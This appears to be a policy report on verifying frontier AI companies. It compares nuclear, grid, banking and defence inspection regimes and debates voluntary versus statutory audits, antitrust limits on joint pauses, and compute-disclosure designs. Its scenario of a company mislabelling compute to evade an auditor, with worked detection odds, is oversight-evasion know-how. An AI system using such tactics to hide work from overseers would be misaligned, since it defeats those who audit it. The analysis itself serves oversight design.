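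INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant where some employees slept on the job. Its inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel INPO convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even a capable private inspector needed more than three years and a regulator's order to deal with one badly run plant.

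Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because every utility joined and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections weren't sceptical enough and asked whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality.

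The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. The NRC meanwhile plans to cut its own inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong. A good private inspector can give a regulator a reason to inspect less at the same time as companies outside the inspector's programme are entering the industry.

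### Voluntary schemes with and without a regulator

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Mitch and colleagues, who compared security rules in several US industries for RAND, recount that the government recommended voluntary reliability measures. The industry created a body now called NERC to oversee them, but some companies didn't fully follow its standards and it couldn't force them to. NERC asked for stronger powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. By then the industry had spent decades developing standards and an organisation that the law could use.

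Payment card companies set up inspection without a law requiring it. After widespread fraud, they agreed on security rules for everyone who handles card payments, since one careless business could endanger the whole system. But researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious security gaps sometimes received certificates.

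*Changing Business as Usual* describes two voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged their mortgage investments, its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it. Electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator reduced its role. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

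### Examiners inside banks

Federal examiners check a bank's finances and how it manages risk. Banks pay much of the cost through fees and deposit-insurance premiums, but they can't dismiss the examiner. The agencies began stationing staff inside the largest banks to watch daily operations. According to the trade publication Banking Exchange, the agencies later reconsidered because staff were scarce and modern banking required a view across the whole industry.

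In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested whether bank examiners learn anything beyond what the figures already show. Predictions based on earlier ratings, financial accounts and market data explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings across 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations. Examiners who visited in person departed further from the predicted ratings, but only by an extra 0.027 of a grade on average. The difference came mostly from privately held banks, about which the public knows less.

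That suggests visits add the most information where little is public. Outsiders know very little about how AI companies train and secure their models, so visits to these companies may well reveal more than visits to a large listed bank.

The ratings also changed what banks did. A bank that received a rating one grade worse than predicted reduced its assets by 5.9%. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* finds that large banks under closer supervision took less risk, with no clear loss in performance.

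Even so, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in March 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report from Congress's audit office, found weaknesses in how two federal agencies escalate their concerns when a bank doesn't act promptly. Tarullo (2026), a Harvard professor, points to an unusual consensus that flawed supervision was to blame for the three large bank failures of 2023. Examiners' strictness also varies over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that it peaked in 2014, after new legislation, and had fallen again before the 2023 failures.

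Access alone therefore doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a finding. An evaluator embedded in an AI company would also need a rule stating who must respond to a warning and by when.

### Defence contractors who assessed themselves

The Pentagon used to let contractors declare that they were protecting sensitive defence information. Mitch and colleagues report that auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that contractors didn't consistently follow the rules. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Pentagon then developed a certification programme that would make many contractors hire an outside assessor.

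Those assessments were due to become compulsory on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended them in July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the rule would drive many businesses out of defence work. There was also a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were around 100, while experts thought the programme needed thousands.

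Contractors still assess themselves, and the government carries out some checks. In August their scores reached a record high, but *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted the scores' accuracy. More than half of respondents to a Pentagon consultation supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were contractors who would have borne the costs, so their support is weak evidence of whether the assessments were needed. The Pentagon's chief information officer made a stronger criticism, that the programme relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. The same criticism applies to testing an AI model once before its release.

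In healthcare, US officials at first relied mostly on hospitals and insurers to assess how well they protected patients' records. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, even as complaints rose.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from a natural tremor, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections also created opportunities for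 spying. The two sides disagreed about other matters as well, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

A simple example shows why scientists couldn't determine the right number of inspections. Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors a year, 10 of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 53% chance. It would take 91 visits to guarantee finding one.

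A treaty on AI training would need a similar number, such as how many unexplained power readings entitle inspectors to enter a data centre. Daley warns that better monitoring won't necessarily make this easier to negotiate, because tools that detect more violations can also expose more secrets. A domestic regulator could avoid much of the bargaining if the law let its inspectors enter whenever they needed to.

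### Which conditions do frontier AI companies meet?

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which system of rules produces the best security, because too little data is public. The cases still suggest that several conditions helped inspection work.

The clearest condition for industry inspection to work is a regulator that can act on what inspectors find. In nuclear power, the NRC backed INPO. In electricity, NERC struggled until it could impose penalties. The United States mostly lacks such a regulator for AI companies. METR can publicly criticise Anthropic, but CAISI can't block a model if Anthropic ignores the criticism. The European Union comes closer to meeting the condition because the European Commission can restrict models on the European market.

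Shared liability gave nuclear operators a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Devanney, a blogger openly hostile to the NRC, explains that the Price-Anderson Act in effect makes them one another's insurers. A separate industry-owned insurer covers damage to members' own plants. It charges less for plants with good INPO grades and requires owners to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, so a utility that left INPO could lose its coverage.

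AI companies have no such arrangement, and no law made OpenAI's rivals share the cost of the attack on Hugging Face. If five companies insured one another in equal shares, an accident at one that caused $10 billion of damage would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would have a reason to want the other four inspected.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly recommends a specialised insurer, ideally one that the leading AI companies own together, to cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. He doesn't expect this to happen unless a law requires insurance and stops each company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it didn't fund the article. He acknowledges that insurance can make companies less careful, and that insurers sometimes charge too little for a risk to win customers.

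AI companies partly meet the condition of a shared reputation. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably turn the public against all of them, and six companies signed the White House accord about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. But an AI company could also gain customers from a competitor's accident, which was much less likely for utilities serving separate regions.

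Inspectors also need enough money, expertise and distance from the industry's lobbyists. INPO's budget in 2010 was more than six times CAISI's current budget. AI companies could easily pay for an equivalent, and INPO's record suggests that an industry-funded body can be effective if a regulator also inspects the companies. *Changing Business as Usual* warned the oil industry against putting its main lobbying group in charge of safety inspections, and the same advice would apply to AI.

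### Where the comparison with nuclear power breaks down

Other industries, including medicine and oil, have considered copying INPO. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO, gives several reasons why this is hard. AI companies differ from nuclear operators in most of these respects.

| | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies |
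|---|---|---|
| **Shared crisis** | Three Mile Island transformed the industry | The Hugging Face attack led to an accord but no joint inspection body |
| **Competition** | Limited, because utilities were regional | Intense |
| **Technology** | Nearly identical | Changes within months |
| **Trade secrets** | Few concerns | Cover much of the evidence |

The lack of cooperation may be the easiest of these to overcome. Nuclear operators were far less united before the 1979 accident, and Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly study of INPO, traces the change to that accident. AI companies would also need assurance that joint inspections wouldn't break competition law, as the inquiry noted for oil companies.

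The speed of change is harder to deal with. At their recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would use 16 times as much compute by the end of a two-year INPO inspection cycle. Government rules can fall even further behind. A review of the federal security programme for chemical plants found that officials hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Rules that specify a result, such as keeping a model off the internet, would last longer than rules that specify the equipment. But Mitch and colleagues point out that rules about results depend more on the inspector's judgment and take more effort to enforce.

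An AI inspector couldn't copy one of INPO's best features, its use of engineers from other utilities, because AI companies can't safely show their methods to a rival's staff. INPO can also circulate lessons without naming the plant, but if an inspector did this for five AI companies, their staff could often guess which company the lesson came from. The companies could still share grades, which would create some of the same peer pressure among chief executives without revealing how anyone trains a model.

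Inspecting so few companies is easier to staff than the Pentagon's programme. But if one of five companies refused, a fifth would go uninspected, and the other four might not want to accept restrictions it had escaped.

Some financial auditing practices depend less on the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the field's rules on conflicts of interest and sharp distinction between error and fraud. An auditor who found capabilities work labelled as safety work would have to make the same distinction. One wrong label might only need correcting, but repeated mislabelling that kept a company just under its cap would justify a much wider search.

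## Should companies build verification first, or should statute require it?

In US nuclear power and electricity, industry inspection started voluntarily and worked best where a regulator could act on the results. People who accept that history still disagree about what AI companies and legislators should do in 2027. Some want companies to build verification and show that it works before the law requires it. Others want the law first, because they expect companies to drop voluntary checks once keeping them would mean giving up something important.

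### The case for starting with the companies

Much of the verification technology isn't ready, and many of the people who could finish it work at the companies. Their engineers know which logs are reliable and how much a monitor would slow the work down. A legislator who chose a verification method today would mostly be guessing.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic backed transparency laws before stricter ones. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could have created pointless work while "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". The disclosures required by transparency laws would provide the evidence for a better law.

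Amodei's November essay describes how one company's example can spread. Anthropic tries to influence its rivals by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and competition for staff and customers then pushes them to follow. He calls Anthropic's latest measures first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", and in the same essay he asks Congress for a law. He therefore wants voluntary action to prepare the way for legislation, not replace it.

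Companies can also start at once. OpenAI's Altman answered Amodei's first essay by saying "we do not believe we need to wait" for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). METR had a team working at Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise. Lifland wants compute disclosures to begin without waiting for legislation too. Once they exist, Lifland argues, companies can "credibly demonstrate things about their workloads", and legislators could copy a working log.

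The White House also prefers to leave the work to the companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes an official who said that the companies have the most expertise and "are not 12-year-olds". The official added that if they think the situation is so dire, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump said of the companies that signed his accord, "They're going to be policing each other". The official's argument is weaker than Amodei's, because it leaves out what a company loses by slowing down alone.

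### The case for starting with a statute

Employees of the leading laboratories described that loss in their July 2026 statement, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives an earlier example from 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. No laboratory did, and Felstead, a legal researcher, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

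Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most direct attack on industry policing itself. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it, and that without government force "this sort of monitoring doesn't work". He expects the evaluators' relationship with AI companies to be closer to that of Arthur Andersen with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud the auditor failed to expose.

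A voluntary scheme also lets a company choose its checker and end the checker's access. Companies that never sign up face no checks, and a false report may lead to little more than embarrassment. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that he welcomes the companies' efforts but considers them insufficient because they depend entirely on goodwill.

The strictest version of this position is a compulsory audit before deployment. Its supporters want an outside body to set a safety standard, an independent auditor to test each model against it and a regulator to block any model that fails. They would start with perhaps a dozen of the largest developers. Their main argument is that a company will lose customers if it alone delays releasing a model it suspects is unsafe. If every company has to pass the same audit, each loses less business by being cautious. They answer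 the complaint about immature tools by saying that a demanding standard would give companies a reason to pay for better ones.

That answer is persuasive for tests that are nearly ready, but a legal deadline can't guarantee a scientific result. An audit tied to deployment could also miss models that companies use only internally, including the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei now supports much of this. His proposal would require outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block or deter a release. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a law should contain and how much to prove before passing it than about whether to have one.

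### Speed against durability

The six signatories of the White House accord promised to hire auditors within 93 days of signing it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after becoming law, and Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. He argues that AI could change completely in that time.

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect about 15 months after the governor vetoed its stricter predecessor. A company and an auditor can agree on a contract sooner than that, but a contract is easier to abandon than a statute. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, and the OpenAI team that was supposed to receive 20% of the company's compute lasted ten.

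Government action doesn't always last either. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Any new president can revoke an executive order, so people who want lasting requirements need a statute, and one that doesn't depend entirely on an agency the next president can weaken.

Voluntary action is fast, which is a good reason to begin pilots now. Congress can draft a law while the pilots run, so legislation doesn't need to wait for them.

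### Fixed rules against changing methods

A law can easily keep a verification method in use after a better one exists. Suppose Congress required companies in 2027 to recompute samples of every training run within a fixed numerical tolerance. If researchers had a better proof system by 2029, companies would have to keep using the old method until Congress acted again.

Supporters of a statute reply that it can specify the result and leave the method to an agency. For example, the law could require an auditor to account for 95% of a company's chip-hours, and the agency could decide which combination of logs, bills and sensors was good enough. The agency would need technical staff, and companies would lobby it for easier methods, but it could correct a mistake much faster than Congress could.

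Several useful duties don't depend on immature technology. A company can already log its computing jobs, keep its bills from cloud providers, admit auditors and be honest with them. The argument that the tools aren't ready is a good objection to compulsory proofs of training, but a poor one to compulsory record-keeping.

### Who checks, and who pays them

Karpf thinks embedded evaluators face a dilemma over pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to the company they are checking, while those who earn as much will be taking money from funders with a stake in that company.

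The dilemma is probably avoidable. Six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, which a donor or an industry-wide levy could cover. INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, already pays industry salaries this way. Matching the tens of millions that companies offer a few top engineers would be much harder.

Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. One alternative is a contractor such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI for its clients but may know less about frontier training. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review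 each other's models, but a rival would know enough to steal from the models it reviewed.

A government checker can lack independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. (CAISI now appears under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) A president could misuse that arrangement to help one company or punish another. A law that requires checks therefore also has to protect the checker, for instance by giving its director a fixed term and barring anyone outside the centre from changing a finding.

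### Trade secrets

Patrick Hedger, policy director of the technology industry group NetChoice, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the FRONTIER Act's compulsory audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which supports the bill, replied that having no independent verifiers would be riskier.

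Much of the risk to company secrets comes from giving any outsider access, whether or not a law requires it. METR already sees confidential material at Anthropic. A legal duty mainly changes who decides what the evaluator sees and what the public learns. Under a voluntary agreement the company usually decides, and the public may not see the most informative evidence, as happened with METR's October report. A statute could give those decisions to a regulator and punish leaks. But it would also mean that more organizations, including the government, held secrets from more companies, which would give hackers more targets.

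Compute disclosures expose less than most other checks because the public sees only percentages. The percentages could still help a rival, since a sudden rise in research's share might reveal that a large training run had begun. A company could reduce this risk by giving the auditor current figures and publishing them three months later.

### Barriers to smaller firms

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US competition agencies. He suspects that large AI companies want rules to keep competitors out. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), he is quoted as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

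Audits do cost small companies proportionately more. The six-person team above would cost a company earning $5 billion a year 0.05% of its revenue, but would cost one earning $50 million nearly 5%. A law could exempt small companies from audits, as the state laws exempt them from their main duties, but a small company can sometimes build a dangerous model, which could then go unaudited.

Leaving the rules vague doesn't necessarily help small firms either. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) complains in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) that uncertainty about which collaborations are legal "falls hardest on Little Tech", because startups can't afford a legal analysis of each one. The firm has an interest in saying this because it invests in startups, but the point is reasonable. A voluntary safety standard could also become a barrier for small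 firms if every large customer expected it, even though no legislator had approved it.

### The influence of leading firms over the rules

A company that builds a working example in effect writes part of any law that copies it. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, which would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. He also cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who argues that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

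Starting with legislation doesn't remove this influence. Anthropic says it will put substantial money behind its legislative proposals, and OpenAI published its own blueprint in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes. Legislators without a working example would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies.

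A pilot at least gives outsiders something to criticise. If two or three companies tried different versions and published their failures as well as their successes, an agency could choose among the versions. A pilot at a single company would give that company far too much influence.

### Competition law and joint slowdowns

Rival companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, however good their reason. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that an agreement between competitors to limit output normally belongs in this group, and that a court could easily see a joint pause as such an agreement.

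The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. The developer tells its competitors, and they stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. But a pause by one company achieves little.
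- If the companies sign a formal agreement, the risk is greatest.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still lets one company's failed test restrict another company's output.

Verification makes the legal problem worse. A pause needs clear commitments, notices, checks and penalties to work, and these also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

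Arguing that the pause was necessary for safety might not help. An engineers' professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic AI risks, but a company couldn't count on it.

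On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. Their evidence includes the approving replies that the other companies' leaders posted on the day of the essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Publicly approving of an essay seems very different from making a binding agreement, but the companies still have to pay to defend the case.

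Losing such a case could be expensive because courts can award three times the actual damage. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $10, the companies would owe $300 million instead of $100 million.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulation. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes a similar view to the administration, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Stan, Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the accord's timetable with the companies. His involvement might reassure the companies about the FTC, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

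Most competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a proposed arrangement in advance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours industry-led safety work, asked the agencies for clear protection for such work.

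In July, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced a bill with narrower protection, which would give AI developers a legal defence when they work together in good faith on certain security risks. Schiff's office gives the example of Chinese campaigns to copy American models by distillation (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Schnabel and Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), arguing that antitrust uncertainty deters even legitimate cooperation. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, companies would have to prove their good faith, and price-fixing, market allocation and similar violations would stay illegal. The bill probably wouldn't protect a joint slowdown, because a slowdown limits output.

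An older law on joint research has the same gap. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the law requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but does not cover agreements that restrict output. He suggests amending the law to allow temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger and that officials can review.

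A statute that required every company to slow down would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. This is a strong reason to legislate first for joint slowdowns, but a much weaker one for verification. A company can hire an auditor and publish its own compute figures without any agreement with its rivals. It runs a greater antitrust risk if it privately shares its research plans with them or promises to stay under a cap as long as they do.

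### Mixed designs

Several designs combine a voluntary start with legal force.

Congress could let companies run pilots but set a date on which verification becomes compulsory. An agency would study the pilots and adopt the methods that worked. The law would need a fallback in case the agency missed its deadline, such as automatically making the pilots' common rules binding. Otherwise the date could slip, as happened when the Pentagon suspended its contractor assessments four months before they were due to become compulsory.

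A statute could also create the duty immediately and leave the technical standards to an agency. Amodei suggests that a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could then test the models. Much would depend on whether the agency had enough staff and could resist pressure from the companies and the White House.

Dean and Larsen favour another option, which is to put voluntary disclosures in documents where false statements are already illegal, such as SB 53 frameworks or financial filings. This needs little new legislation, and executives who sign a false statement may face personal consequences. But securities law covers facts that matter to investors, and a court might decide that a wrong figure for safety research didn't. Companies without publicly traded securities usually have fewer filings to put the figures in.

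Legislators could instead reward companies that accept audits. The reward might be a limit on damages, as in the joint research law, or a defence that the company must prove, as in the Schiff and Banks bill. A company might buy a shallow audit just to get the protection, so the law would have to set a minimum standard for the audit and withhold protection for anything the company concealed from the auditor.

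### A compute disclosure that starts in 2027

Suppose there are five frontier companies, each with a million H100s. On 1 March 2027, four of them start publishing their compute allocations every two weeks. Each of the four hires an auditor and separately decides to keep capabilities research at 15% of its compute. The fifth refuses to take part. The table shows how each arrangement would treat the company that refuses, a company that misreports and a company that withdraws. It assumes the pilots become compulsory on 1 January 2029.

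| Arrangement | Refusal | Misreporting | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary only** | No legal penalty | The auditor can object publicly if its contract allows | Access ends |
| **Pilot with a legal date** | Possible until 2029 | Little penalty until 2029 | Possible until 2029 |
| **Statutory duty, agency standards** | Illegal | Fines and an official investigation | Illegal |
| **Filings that punish false statements** | No penalty for silence | A penalty if officials can prove the violation | The company stops making the statement |
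| **Protection for audited companies** | No protection | Protection lost | No protection for later conduct |

**If one company refuses.** The four participants use 150,000 chips each for capabilities research, or 600,000 altogether. If the fifth devotes 64% of its compute to such research, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a company racing ahead, it uses 640,000, more than the other four combined. That gives the four a strong reason to give up their limits. They could hope that customers and job applicants would put pressure on the fifth company, but a joint refusal to do business with it might break competition law.

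Punishing false statements but not silence could encourage companies to publish nothing. A duty to disclose fixes this, and the penalty of $1 million a day in the July FRONTIER text would cost a company that refused about $30 million a month. Even then, the fifth company could comply by truthfully reporting 64%. Everyone would know it was racing, but it wouldn't have to slow down unless the law also limited research.

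Suppose one of the four companies reports 15% but uses 25%, and labels the difference as customer service and safety research. The hidden 100,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in 29 days. About 12% of the compute it reports for other uses would be mislabelled (10 ÷ 85). An auditor who samples 30 jobs from those uses at random, weighted by compute, has a 98% chance of drawing at least one with a false label. If the auditor recognises only half of the false labels, the chance of catching at least one is still 84%.

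The penalty is a bigger problem than detection. If chips like these rent for $2 an hour, the hidden ones have a rental value of $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation equals five hours of their use. Even a fine of $1 million a day would be only about a fifth of their rental value, so a company might accept it as a business expense. The FRONTIER text's penalty for defying a government order, $10 million a day, would exceed the rental value. It would be simpler to fine the company a multiple of the rental value of the compute it hid.

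The company would probably say it had made an honest mistake about categories. If it had given the auditor a hash of the log every day, it couldn't relabel old jobs undetected once an investigation began. The original labels and staff messages might then show whether anyone had chosen the labels to stay under 15%.

Suppose another participating company withdraws on 1 September 2027, after 13 disclosures, because a rival has released a better model. Under a purely voluntary scheme, outsiders would have six months of figures and no way to tell what the company did next. A contract could require 90 days' notice, which would keep the auditor in the company until 30 November and add about six more disclosures. The company could still break the contract and pay whatever damages a court awarded.

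If verification became mandatory in January 2029, the company would gain 16 months without checks by leaving the pilot. Congress could make those months less useful by requiring every large developer to keep its job logs, cloud bills and records of chip purchases from the day the law passed. An auditor could examine the missing period later, both for the company that left and for the one that refused to join. Keeping these records needs no new technology, and it wouldn't force anyone to reveal a secret before the rules for protecting it were ready.

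If statute required verification immediately, a company couldn't withdraw from it but might try to dismiss a troublesome auditor. The law could require the company to get a regulator's approval before dismissing an auditor, and require the departing auditor to give the regulator a written account of any unresolved dispute.
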